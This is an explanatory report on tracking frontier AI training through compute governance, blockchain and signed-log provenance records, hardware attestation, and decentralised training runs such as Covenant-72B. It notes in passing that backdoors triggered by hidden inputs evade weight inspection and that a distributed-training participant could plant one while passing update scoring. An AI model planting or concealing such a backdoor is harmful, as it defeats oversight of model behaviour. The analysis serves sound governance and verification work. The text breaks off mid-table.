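# Compute governance and blockchain ledgers as ways to track frontier AI training

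## What can be known about a training run, and how a ledger works

Compute governance means tracking or steering artificial intelligence through the chips and data centres needed to develop it. The United States began to restrict sales of AI chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022, and many other proposals have followed, from registers of chips to duties on the companies that rent them out. A separate group of proposals would record a training run's data, steps and finished model in a ledger, usually a blockchain. A ledger is a list that people can add to but nobody can secretly change. Both groups of proposals are meant to address the fact that a company can train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, without anyone outside knowing. Before 2023 the US government typically learned of such a model only when its maker announced it, according to *Computing Power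 and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### What shows from outside

A training run is the computation that produces a model's parameters from data. The parameters are numbers that determine how the model responds to an input, and a large model has billions of them. They start out more or less random. The chips pass a batch of data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this with one batch after another for weeks or months, and the developer ends up with a file of the final parameters. The size of a run is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The number of FLOPs in the largest runs roughly doubled every six months after 2010, because developers found that more computing reliably gave better models.

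Most inputs to a training run leave no outward trace. Training data and code, like the finished model, are files that anyone who has them can copy almost for free. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, which was also easy to copy, and failed. Talent is also hard to track, because nobody has a good way to count it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons why chips are different. They are physical objects, so an owner can stop others from using them. An inspector can count them, and each type has a published speed. Large numbers of them need large buildings and a lot of power, and few firms make them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates in *AI Chip Sales* that five designers (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI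 computing capacity. Ownership is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of that capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

Outsiders can learn a lot about an AI data centre from its buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres explains that its researchers look in satellite images for cooling units outside a building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation, then search local permit records. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling capacity. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

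The method can miss data centres. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, though it can house tens of thousands of chips, and smaller sites often escape the news reports that start a search. A bigger problem is that the method can estimate a building's power but reveals very little about its purpose. Most data centres also handle work unrelated to AI, and most AI computing goes into running finished models for users, which looks the same as training from the air. Epoch AI often cannot even establish which company is using a site, because the rental contracts are secret.

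### From chips to FLOP

Suppose, all the same, that an outsider knows how many chips a developer has. Simple arithmetic connects that number to the size of a run:

N = F / (r × u × t)

N is the number of chips, F the size of the run in FLOP, r the peak speed of one chip, u the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice, and t the length of the run in seconds.

NVIDIA's H100 is the chip commonly used as a yardstick. NVIDIA lists its speed at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits) as 1,979 trillion FLOP a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips zeros and that ordinary training runs do not use. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing centre's page on the chip, gives half that value without sparsity, so r is about 10^15. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. A value of 40% is assumed for u because chips in a large run spend much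 of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. One H100 then delivers about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government, needs about 32,000 of them.

The inputs are uncertain. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a worked example from the European Commission's guidelines that equates 370,000 H100-hours with 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That implies about 49% of the 16-bit peak, and at that rate 26,000 chips would be enough. Numerical precision has a larger effect. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers. An H100 runs twice as fast at that precision, which lowers the requirement to about 16,000 chips. A developer could also use 16,000 chips at the lower speed for 180 days. So a chip count alone leaves the size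 of a run uncertain by a factor of two or more.

The power needed is easier to estimate. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 32,000 chips draw about 41 MW. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for other equipment and cooling, the site would need about 55 to 65 MW. Epoch AI puts each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 147 MW, so a run that no publicly known model had matched in early 2024 would now fill less than half of one such building. It would also fit in a site of under 100 MW, the size class in which Epoch AI expects to miss the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, of which 32,000 chips are about 0.2%.

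The calculation also gives only an upper limit. At full speed for 90 days, the same chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision, but they could have spent that time training twenty small models or answering customers' questions. An outsider can't tell which without a record from the chips or from someone who could observe the work.

### Hashes, ledgers and blockchains

Anyone who relies on such a record will want to know that nobody has altered it since. The basic tool for checking this is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function turns an input of nearly any size into a string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for SHA-256, the function that Bitcoin uses. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a very different one. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency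 NIST, shows that the SHA-256 hash of "1" begins 6b86b273 and that of "2" begins d4735e3a. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. Finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash would take about 2^128 attempts on average, which would have taken the whole Bitcoin network some 36 trillion years at its 2015 speed.

A developer can therefore publish the hash of a data set today, keep the data set secret, and give it to an auditor two years later. If the auditor computes the same hash, the data set has not changed, but the match does not prove that the developer trained a model on it.

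Now suppose that the developer saves its half-trained model every day and enters the hash of each saved copy in a ledger. A digital signature shows whose entry it is. The developer signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. (The signature points to whoever holds the key. Linking the key to a named company takes some process outside the ledger.)

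Software then gathers the entries into blocks. Each block has a header containing a timestamp, a hash of the block's entries and the hash of the previous block's header, which links the blocks into a chain. If someone alters an entry in block 10, the hash of that block's entries changes, so the header changes, and the header's hash no longer matches the one stored in block 11. To hide the edit, the forger has to rewrite block 11 as well, which breaks the link to block 12, and so on to the end of the chain.

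A ledger's sole owner could do all that rewriting with little trouble. A blockchain is harder to tamper with because many computers keep a copy, check every new block independently, and follow a set procedure for agreeing on which block comes next. A forger has to overpower the other computers or get them to accept the forged version.

Blockchains differ mainly in who runs those computers. In a public blockchain, of which Bitcoin is the best known, anyone may add or read blocks. Some participants will be dishonest, so the procedure for adding blocks makes influence expensive. Under Bitcoin's "proof of work", a computer earns the right to add a block by guessing numbers until a hash falls below a target. In a simplified version, Yaga and colleagues needed 10,730,896 guesses to find a hash that started with six zeros. In other public blockchains, participants lock up money instead. A "permissioned"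 blockchain, whose members must be admitted, avoids most of this expense. An owner or a group of organisations decides who may add blocks and can also limit who reads them. The members know one another and can expel or sue a cheat.

Both kinds can be altered. On a public blockchain, a party with more than half of the computing power used to add blocks can build a longer chain, which the other computers will accept as the true one. On a blockchain limited to admitted members, the owner or the group can replace any number of blocks. Users can also agree on a change. In 2016, after an attacker took about $50 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a clear majority of its users moved to a new version that returned the money. Everyone could see the change, so "cannot be quietly changed" describes a ledger better than "unchangeable".

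For training records, the choice between the two depends partly on secrecy. A hash hides a file's contents, but competitors can still tell from daily entries by one key on a public blockchain that a run is in progress and how long it has lasted.

Attestation lets a checker verify what a chip is running without relying on its owner's word. The manufacturer stores a private key in the chip, where the owner should be unable to extract it. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs a statement containing the hash and the chip's identity. A checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the program the owner agreed to run. The H100 already has much of the machinery for this in its "trusted execution environment", which isolates a workload from the rest of the system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues,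 2026), a survey of work combining cryptography and AI, classes such environments with blockchains as "trusted computers" and describes their product as a certificate that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. Forging a certificate is nearly impossible as long as the cryptography holds and nobody has extracted the key. But a certificate covers only that program and input on that chip, so if a developer attests half its chips and leaves out the rest, every certificate from the first half will still pass.

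### False entries and missing entries

Checking a record for tampering will not reveal entries that were false when somebody made them, or chips, customers and training runs that nobody recorded.

If a developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on a training run but records 9 × 10^25, the entry can still have the right format and a valid signature. The computers on the network will then accept it, copy it, and preserve it for as long as the blockchain lasts. Yaga and colleagues note that a blockchain can store what people and sensors report, but there may be no way to tell from within it whether a report is true. Reports can be false because people lie or make mistakes, or because instruments break. Yaga and colleagues add that other digital systems have the same problem. Few of those systems, however, are reputed to be impossible to falsify. Software that fetches outside data for a blockchain (an "oracle")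 does not help much because, as Allen and colleagues explain, it can establish which source the data came from, but the source may still be wrong.

Some designs do test entries before accepting them. *Promoting Distributed Trust in Machine Learning and Computational Simulation* (Bore, Raman and colleagues, 2018) describes an IBM system for malaria simulations in which other members recompute a result and endorse it only if their own is close enough. The recomputation provides all the evidence that the result is right, and the ledger exposes any change made afterwards. Repeating the whole 10^26 frontier run would occupy another 32,000 chips for another 90 days, so a checker would have to recompute only samples of it or find a test that needs less computation.

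Missing entries are the harder problem, because they leave a checker nothing to test. A blockchain's computers can confirm that every accepted entry is still there, but not that every required entry was submitted. The only way to find missing entries is a second, independent count. As of 3 December 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that its database of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database alone could not have produced that figure, which comes from comparing its sites with an estimate of all the AI chips ever sold. The sales estimate is itself uncertain because companies do not disclose exact sales for most chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales figures. This is one reason the interval is so wide.

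This suggests three questions to ask about any scheme for making training runs visible. The first is who makes the record. It might be the developer, its cloud provider, the chip's manufacturer, a government office or the chip itself, and some of these would gain from a false entry. The second is what ties the record to the facts, which could be a signature, an attestation, a repeat of the computation, an inspector's visit or just the penalty for lying. The third is what the record leaves out, either by design, since most reporting duties apply only above a certain size, or because someone has evaded it.

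The last question is who may read the record, and the answer often decides the rest. Missing entries are found by comparing two records, which requires someone who can read both. But a list of who is training what, on which chips and where, is also worth stealing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that such information could become a prime target for espionage once regulators hold it.

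## Recording data sets, training steps and models on a blockchain

Researchers began putting machine-learning records on blockchains well before governments took an interest in the size of training runs. They wanted to let organisations that did not trust one another share data and models. Three of their designs, from 2018, 2020 and 2024, concerned malaria, surgery and copyright rather than frontier models, but a ledger of training runs involves the same choices about what to store, who may write to it and who may read it.

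### Records that people write

Bore and colleagues designed their 2018 system so that a health ministry could trace how the results of malaria simulations came about. A ministry choosing between bed nets and indoor spraying may have to rely on simulations that others ran, because repeating them is expensive. The system used Hyperledger Fabric, software for permissioned blockchains. Each research organisation would run a node, a computer that keeps its own copy of the ledger. The test network had three nodes.

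The ledger holds descriptions of the models, a log of the steps in each simulation, and the results that have passed a check. Input files and raw results are stored in Cloudant, an ordinary IBM database. When a worker (a program that runs simulations) reports a result, the system picks several members to run the same simulation again. If the reported result is close enough to the average of their results, it goes into a block. Otherwise the system flags it and suggests that other workers repeat the job. An exact match can't be required because the simulation software gives somewhat different results each time.

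In the main test, 144 workers ran eight simulations each, which gave 1,152 sources of results, and the researchers made a tenth of those sources faulty. Sources with a strong bias towards bed nets were easy to detect. If they had been no different from the honest ones, a gap as large as the one observed would turn up less than once in 50 billion trials. Sources that were merely noisy were much harder to detect, since a gap as large as theirs would turn up by chance 13% of the time. Every source involved in a failed check got a mark against it, so when the bias was very strong, the software that looked for faulty sources began to class honest ones as suspect. For training records, this means that repeating the work can expose large and consistent falsification, but any tolerance for honest differences leaves room for small falsifications to go undetected.

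*Distributed Ledger for Provenance Tracking of Artificial Intelligence Assets* (Lüthi, Gagnaux and Gygli, 2020) puts its ledger on Ethereum, which opens it to everyone. The system has entries for data sets, models and "operations", which can be any algorithm applied to the others. Each entry contains a hash of the file, a web address for downloading it, a short description, and a list of its "parents", the items it came from. A model's parents might be a labelled data set and a training algorithm, and the model can itself be a parent of a later version. Anyone can trace a model's full ancestry by following the parents back.

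A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, writes these entries. The files are encrypted and stored elsewhere. Someone who wants a file publishes a request that includes a public key. If the owner agrees, the owner encrypts the file's key with that public key and publishes the result, which only the requester can decrypt. The ledger therefore publicly lists everyone who has received access, though nobody can stop them from passing the key on.

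Any Ethereum account may add an entry, and the smart contract makes that account the item's "maintainer". The contract never handles the file, so it can't check whether the account's owner made it or whether the listed parents contributed to it. If a developer omits an embarrassing data set from a model's parents, the model's recorded lineage will be incomplete.

Lüthi and colleagues tried the design on a Technical University of Munich project that was developing models to recognise the stages of an operation from operating theatre recordings. Recording the project from raw data to finished models took ten steps, which cost between 14 and 33 US cents each and about $2.20 in total. One of their numbers must be wrong, because the Ethereum fee they state would make the costs a tenth of these amounts. The cost depends on the length of the entry, not the size of the file, so recording a frontier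 model would cost no more than recording a small one. However, they ran the trial only on a local network, an entry can have at most about 1,200 parents, and all descriptions are public.

*Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (Sai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents IBIS, a system for cases where public descriptions would not suit the developer, such as negotiating with newspapers for the right to train on their articles. IBIS runs on Canton, a permissioned blockchain, and keeps separate registries of data sets, licences and models. The developer registers a data set with its source address and copyright owner, and a smart contract checks for a valid licence. If there isn't one, the copyright owner drafts and signs an agreement, which becomes a licence signed by both parties when the developer accepts it. After training, the developer registers the model, the data sets it used and any earlier model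 it was built on. The records are linked in both directions, so an expired licence can be traced to every model that depends on it.

The licence is the best-supported entry in any of the three systems, because two parties with opposing interests have to sign it. The entries for data sets and models need only the developer's signature, and their standard fields include no hash of the data or the finished model, a weakness that Lüthi and colleagues avoided. A data set's entry gives a name and a web address, and the page at that address can change after the entry is recorded. Users can add fields, so this would be easy to fix.

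Deciding who can read the ledger is harder. In Hyperledger Fabric, every member that shares a ledger holds a full copy, while Canton sends each node only the entries to which its owner is a party. Canton's approach protects trade secrets because only the developer can see its data-set and model entries. A copyright owner can see the licences it has signed, and may receive a notice about a new model if the licence requires one, but it can't search the ledger to find out whether somebody used its work. A regulator can't either, unless the developer admits it as an observer.

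Sai and colleagues tested IBIS with three nodes on a single rented machine. Finding a model's data sets took about 1.5 seconds and finding its licences about 3 seconds. The times did not depend on how many companies used the system, but they rose in proportion to the number of data sets behind each model. The tests went no higher than 100 data sets. IBIS allows one copyright owner per data set, so a collection of web pages from a million owners would need a million entries. Sai and colleagues do not address how the developer would identify those owners.

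All three designs keep the large files off the ledger, which is almost unavoidable with a frontier model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes. If the developer saved a copy to the ledger every day for 90 days, every node would have to store 72 terabytes. The hashes of those 90 copies would take up less than three kilobytes. But a hash is useful only to someone who can get the file, and Allen and colleagues observe that users of existing systems often have no direct access to the training data and saved models that the records refer to.

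### Records that chips sign

In these systems, people or ordinary software supply the entries. On 18 December 2024, EQTY Lab, a company in Los Angeles, announced Verifiable Compute, a product that takes them from hardware. According to EQTY Lab (2024), it provides certificates for AI training, benchmark tests and inference (running a finished model). The hardware consists of Nvidia's GPUs and Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors, according to TelecomTalk's *EQTY Lab, Intel, and Nvidia Launch Verifiable Compute AI Framework*. The ledger is Hedera, a public network that is governed by global enterprises, according to Hedera (2024).

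According to Hedera, a computation runs inside a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), and the hardware produces attestations. EQTY Lab's system then compiles these into a manifest and "anchors" it to the ledger, where it gets a timestamp. Anchoring normally means that the ledger stores a hash of the manifest, while the manifest itself stays with the customer.

The timestamp helps an auditor check older attestations after a chip's private key is stolen. A thief who extracts the key in March can sign false attestations with any date, so the auditor can no longer trust an attestation dated January on its own. If the ledger received its hash in January, however, the auditor knows that the attestation existed before the theft. This works only if the auditor knows when the theft took place, which may be hard to establish.

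Hardware can also link the entries. Allen and colleagues point out that a model trained inside a trusted execution environment can come with an attestation of who contributed the data and how the training was done. They caution that researchers keep finding side channels, which are ways to learn secrets from a chip's timing or power use. They also caution that moving large amounts of data in and out of the protected environment is slow because the chip has to encrypt it, and frontier training moves a great deal. EQTY Lab advertises a speed-up of more than 400,000 times over "conventional methods", but that comparison does not measure how much the product would slow down an ordinary training run.

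There is little sign that frontier AI developers use such systems. EQTY Lab said in December 2024 that its first clients came from the life sciences, the public sector, finance and the media. In July 2025 EQTY Lab (2025) announced a version for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the British cloud company SCAN had deployed and Accenture's public-sector laboratory in Brussels planned to test. Neither announcement names a frontier AI developer as a customer, though one may have signed up since.

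### One run in four entries

To see what such records can reveal, suppose a developer trains a large model for 90 days on 38,600 H100 chips, using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It signs four entries and puts them on a public blockchain. It makes the entries for the data and the code the day before training starts, and the other two the day after training ends.

| Entry | What the developer writes | What an auditor can do two years later |
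|---|---|---|
| Data | Hash of the data set | Hash the data set again and compare |
| Code | Hash of the training program and its settings | Hash the program again and compare |
| Compute | "9 × 10^25 FLOP" | Confirm who signed the number, and when |
| Final weights | Hash of the file of parameters | Hash the file again and compare |

Suppose a newspaper sues a developer, which deletes the newspaper's articles from its archive before giving the data set to the court's expert. The expert computes the data set's hash and finds that it doesn't match the one on the blockchain. If the developer had hashed each of the data set's 10,000 files and recorded a hash of the list of those hashes, the expert could ask for the list, check it against the blockchain and find out which files had changed. The same comparison would expose altered code, or a less dangerous model submitted for inspection in place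 of the real one. It shows only that a file differs from the recorded one, so the developer could still blame a damaged disk, but it could not pass off the altered data as the original.

The compute figure is the false entry from the earlier example, which is too low by a quarter. The auditor has nothing to compare it with, because no file corresponds to it. The developer could add a hash of its usage logs, but it could falsify the logs before hashing them. Suppose the auditor also knows from another source that the developer had 38,600 H100s busy for 90 days. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The true figure implies that they achieved 40% of that, and the false one implies 30%, which the developer could easily attribute to a slow network and a few breakdowns. So the auditor could use the chip count to detect a figure that was too low by a factor of ten,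 but not one that was too low by a quarter.

A month later, the developer could train a second model on the same chips with the same code, using a data set that includes the newspaper's articles, and record nothing. All the entries for the original run would still match. The blockchain would have no gap where the missing entries should be, because other people's entries fill its blocks either way.

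A less obvious way for the developer to cheat is to record every entry but hash one data set and train on another. Every file will still match its hash, because nothing on the ledger links the fourth entry to the other three.

### Is a record of provenance worth having?

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* argues, as its main objection, that recording a model's provenance on a blockchain does not prove that the record is true. Allen and colleagues list the idea that recording a model's data on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy among the field's "misconceptions and half-truths". They say an auditor usually cannot check the record by repeating the training with the recorded data and code and comparing the hashes of the weights, because most training involves chance and even a perfect copy of the process will not reproduce the weights.

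Part of the reason is that chips round every number to a fixed number of digits, so the sum of three numbers can depend on which two the chip adds first. When thousands of chips work in parallel, the order varies from one run to the next. The resulting differences are tiny but change the hash, so even an honest developer would fail the test. Allen and colleagues call the check infeasible "even in principle", which seems too strong, since software can force a fixed order of addition at a slower speed. Without that fixed order, the auditor has no exact result to compare.

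An auditor could accept weights that are merely close, as the IBM system does with malaria results. But Allen and colleagues, discussing networks that pay strangers to train models, point out that two sets of weights can be close together and still behave differently. A cheat could look for weights within the permitted distance that misbehave on particular inputs. Researchers are working on cryptographic proofs that a given training run produced given weights, but these are far harder to make for training than for running a model.

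Another objection in the survey is that knowing exactly what data went into a model is not enough to predict what it will do, because the training procedure and the computing environment also matter. Even an auditor who has the weights has no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. This is a good argument against companies that sell blockchain records as evidence that a model is safe. False and missing entries are a bigger problem than this one for a government that wants to know which large training runs took place, who carried them out and how big they were.

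Supporters tend to overstate what a blockchain record can prove. Sai and colleagues write that signed data on a blockchain forms a lasting record that "accurately reflects" an event, but a signature cannot show that the data are accurate. *Blockchain as a Platform for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency* (Akther, Arobee and colleagues, 2025) relies more on timestamps and on the links between entries, which give auditors a trail to follow. The argument is most convincing when it starts from these features. If nobody can quietly change a dated entry, a developer has to commit to an account of its training before it knows what evidence will come out.

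If a developer records a false compute figure on a blockchain, a former employee could still give a regulator the real usage logs three years later. The regulator could compare those logs with a precise figure that the company had dated and signed. Without that entry, the developer could say that it had never worked out an exact number, or that the logs came from another project. Each additional record could also contradict the false figure, so to keep the lie consistent, the developer would have had to falsify its logs, cloud bills and investor reports in the same way from the beginning, and persuade everyone involved to keep quiet.

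How much this deters a developer depends on whether somebody can obtain the contradicting evidence and whether the law punishes the false entry. A developer could also enter the hashes of five different data sets under five unrelated keys and, if sued, reveal whichever one suits its defence. Requiring each company to use a single registered key and enter one data set per run would stop this, but some authority would have to enforce the rule. The deterrent also doesn't apply to the unrecorded second run, because the developer has made no statement for anyone to contradict.

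### A signed log with witnesses

In this example, the blockchain mainly dates the entries and keeps them unchanged. Allen and colleagues briefly mention another system that does this, certificate transparency, which the web has used for years. A web certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain site, and browsers use it to tell a bank's real site from a fake. The companies that issue certificates sometimes make mistakes or get hacked, so they now enter certificates in public logs. Each log has a single operator and needs no mining or cryptocurrency.

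The operator hashes each of the four entries to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34, and hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root, which it signs and publishes. To prove that the compute figure (entry 3) is in the log, the operator sends a checker h4 and h12. The checker hashes the figure to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and should arrive at the published root. For a log with a million entries, such a proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's root covers all of yesterday's entries in the same order, and an operator that has deleted or altered an old entry can't produce this proof.

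An operator could still cheat by keeping two versions of the log and showing one to the regulator and the other to everyone else. Independent organisations called witnesses make this harder. Each witness receives every new root, checks that it extends the previous one, and adds its own signature. If checkers accept only roots that three of five witnesses have signed, two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to act dishonestly and sign both. Witnesses don't have to store the entries or agree on what they mean.

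Such a log would date the four entries and expose changes to them as well as a blockchain would, at a lower cost. It could even be safer than a permissioned blockchain run by five AI developers, who could agree to rewrite their ledger. If a university, an auditor and a foreign standards agency acted as witnesses to the log, they would have little reason to help the developers change it. The main advantage of a public blockchain is that no single operator can refuse an entry or shut the ledger down. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has gone more than a decade without a major outage. That could matter to rival governments, which have no operator they both trust, as in proposals for ledgers in arms control. A national regulator that collects records from companies under its own laws has less need for a public blockchain. IBIS also uses its blockchain to make linked changes together, so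 that the records of a model and its data sets stay consistent, but ordinary databases can do that too.

Browsers do much more than the logs themselves to prevent missing entries in the web's certificate logs. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is nearly useless. Neither a blockchain nor a better log would bring this enforcement to training records. Certificates are also readable, so a bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. Outsiders could not recognise anything in training records that consist of hashes.

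A model works equally well whether or not it has been logged, so copying the web's arrangement would require someone to refuse unlogged models, and that person would have to know which model was answering. Anthropic took a step toward this in November 2026 with a research prototype called FlashProve. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash, and then supplies a cryptographic proof with each reply that those weights produced it. If the commitment were also in a public log, a customer's software could reject replies from unlogged models.

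This currently takes too much computation for everyday use. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, but making it takes at least 70 times as much GPU time as the computation it covers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic has announced no plan to build FlashProve into its commercial services. The prototype also proves replies only from a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In a test of 192 replies from the usual decimal version, none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every word. Allen and colleagues describe an approach that needs less computation, in which the provider also commits to the intermediate results of each computation and the checker inspects a random path through them. It adds only milliseconds and can expose a provider that has substituted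 a different model, but a provider that fabricates the intermediate results may still go undetected.

FlashProve does not show how the weights were produced, so a logged model could still have a false compute figure. A refusal by customers would also affect only the models a company offers them, so a developer that trained a model solely for its own use could leave the log empty.

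## Training runs coordinated on a public blockchain

In a few recent projects, training depends on the ledger, whereas a developer could switch off any of the ledgers described so far and keep training. Strangers with chips in different places train one model together, and a blockchain registers them, collects scores for their work and pays them in cryptocurrency. Participants want their work recorded because they aren't paid for it otherwise.

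The main example is the training of Covenant-72B, a language model with about 72.7 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, call it the largest collaborative training run over the internet to date. Most of them work at Covenant AI. The company's training platform, Templar, used Bittensor, a blockchain built to reward AI work.

### One round of training

Chips in a data centre combine their changes to the parameters after every batch, over very fast cables. The internet is too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that sharing every change in full at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second would stretch the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, to 5,000 years. Covenant-72B's participants shared their changes rarely and sent very little data each time.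 Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least one server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips.

Every participant starts a round with an identical copy of the model and trains it alone for 30 batches on its assigned data. This takes 20 minutes and covers about 12 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). The participant then computes an update, which is the old parameters minus the new ones. At four bytes per number, the update takes up 291 gigabytes.

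To shrink the update, the participant's software divides it into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds them to two bits. Each number kept needs another 12 bits to mark its position. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, and the whole update to about 2 gigabytes. The software stores what it left out, reduces it by 5% and adds it to the next round's update, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent.

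The participants upload their updates to storage accounts at Cloudflare, a US internet company. Software that scores the updates picks up to 20 of them, and every participant downloads those and computes:

new parameters = old parameters − α × (sum of the chosen updates ÷ their number)

The factor α was 1 until late in the run, when progress stalled and the team lowered it to 0.65. Every participant does the same calculation on the same files, so their copies match again and the next round can begin.

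Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds a round, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time. The connection speeds they give, 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, seem too low for this, because uploading one update would take more than two minutes and downloading 19 others about ten minutes. The times roughly fit if the speeds are in megabytes, which are eight times larger. A participant would then have needed to download at about 4 gigabits a second, which is normal in a data centre but rare in a home.

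### Sorting good updates from bad

Anyone could join without approval, so the project had to guard against people who wanted payment for no work. It did this with a scoring system called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet's earlier use in training a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

A program called a validator first runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether an update arrived and whether its sender is working from the current model. It then tests a few of them more closely. For each one, it measures the model's error on a small sample of text, applies the participant's update and measures the error again. If the error falls, for example from 2.50 to 2.49, the update helped. Small samples give noisy results, so the validator also keeps a running ranking of participants, similar to chess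 ratings.

A participant could cheat by copying someone else's update. To catch this, the validator tests each update on text assigned to the sender and on other text. An honest update should improve the model most on the text it came from, so a participant whose update helps more on the other text gets a negative score. The software also scales each update against the median size so that no participant can dominate the average with a very large one.

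This check takes far less computation than the one in Bore and colleagues' malaria system, where other members had to repeat whole simulations. However, it measures whether an update is useful, not how much computing went into it. It probably can't detect a backdoor either, since a participant could send updates that plant one while also reducing the error on ordinary text.

On average, 24.4 participants sent an update in each round, and 16.9 of those updates counted. Some of the rejected updates came from honest participants, because Covenant AI deliberately kept more participants active than it needed so that a spare could replace anyone who dropped out.

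### What a reader of the blockchain can learn

Bittensor consists of "subnets", each devoted to one task. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, a subnet can have up to 192 "miners", who do the work, and 64 validators, who score it and put up a deposit in Bittensor's currency, TAO. The system combines the validators' scores and pays the miners accordingly. Participants in Templar, which was subnet 3, exchanged their updates through Cloudflare partly to avoid writing them to the blockchain, which mainly holds registrations, scores and payments.

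Each participant appears on the blockchain as a numbered ID. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 IDs over the run. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can pass to a new owner, but the true number might be smaller because one person could register several IDs.

An outsider cannot learn the participants' names or countries from the IDs, or whether they owned or rented their chips. A company that paid its contributors by bank transfer would need to know who they were, but the blockchain made it possible to pay them without identifying them. Cloudflare, which has an account for each storage space, may know more about the participants than any reader of the blockchain.

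An outsider can, however, check the size of the run quite well. Computing a model's output takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. So:

F = 6 × P × T

Training a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The run had 6,190 rounds, and 16.9 updates per round at about 12 million tokens each would make 1.23 trillion tokens, which is within 12% of the reported total. That is much closer than a chip count would allow. However, this check relies on the developers' figure for batches per round, and it leaves out the computation behind rejected updates, which would add roughly 40%.

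The ledger does not record all of the model's training. Covenant AI did the last stage "offline", fine-tuning the model on 14.8 billion tokens of example conversations and other tasks. This took about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.4% of the main run's compute, but it turned a text predictor into a chatbot. Anyone can also download the model under its open licence and train it further without recording anything.

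Anyone can read Bittensor's blockchain, but it differs from Bitcoin's in who adds the blocks. CVJ.CH reports that Bittensor uses "proof of authority", controlled by one organisation, the Opentensor Foundation. A reader who distrusts the foundation therefore gets little of the protection that a public blockchain normally offers.

### Psyche, and how good the models are

Nous Research, an American AI company, built a similar system called Psyche on Solana, another public blockchain. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), many Nous researchers initially opposed using a blockchain but changed their minds after a breakthrough in decentralised training. Participants in Psyche exchange updates directly with one another, while Solana handles the coordination (LambdaClass, *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*). Psyche's first large run trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model.

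Psyche began with restricted participation. *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* describes Nous Research's plan to screen chip providers during the test phase and open the network to everyone over time. Nous could therefore know who took part in the Consilience run, even if the blockchain did not show it.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Consilience, with the earlier internet-trained model INTELLECT-1 from the startup Prime Intellect, and with two models trained in ordinary data centres, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. The FLOP figures in the table come from the formula above.

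| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Where and by whom | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Internet, approved participants | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Internet, approved participants | 24.2% |
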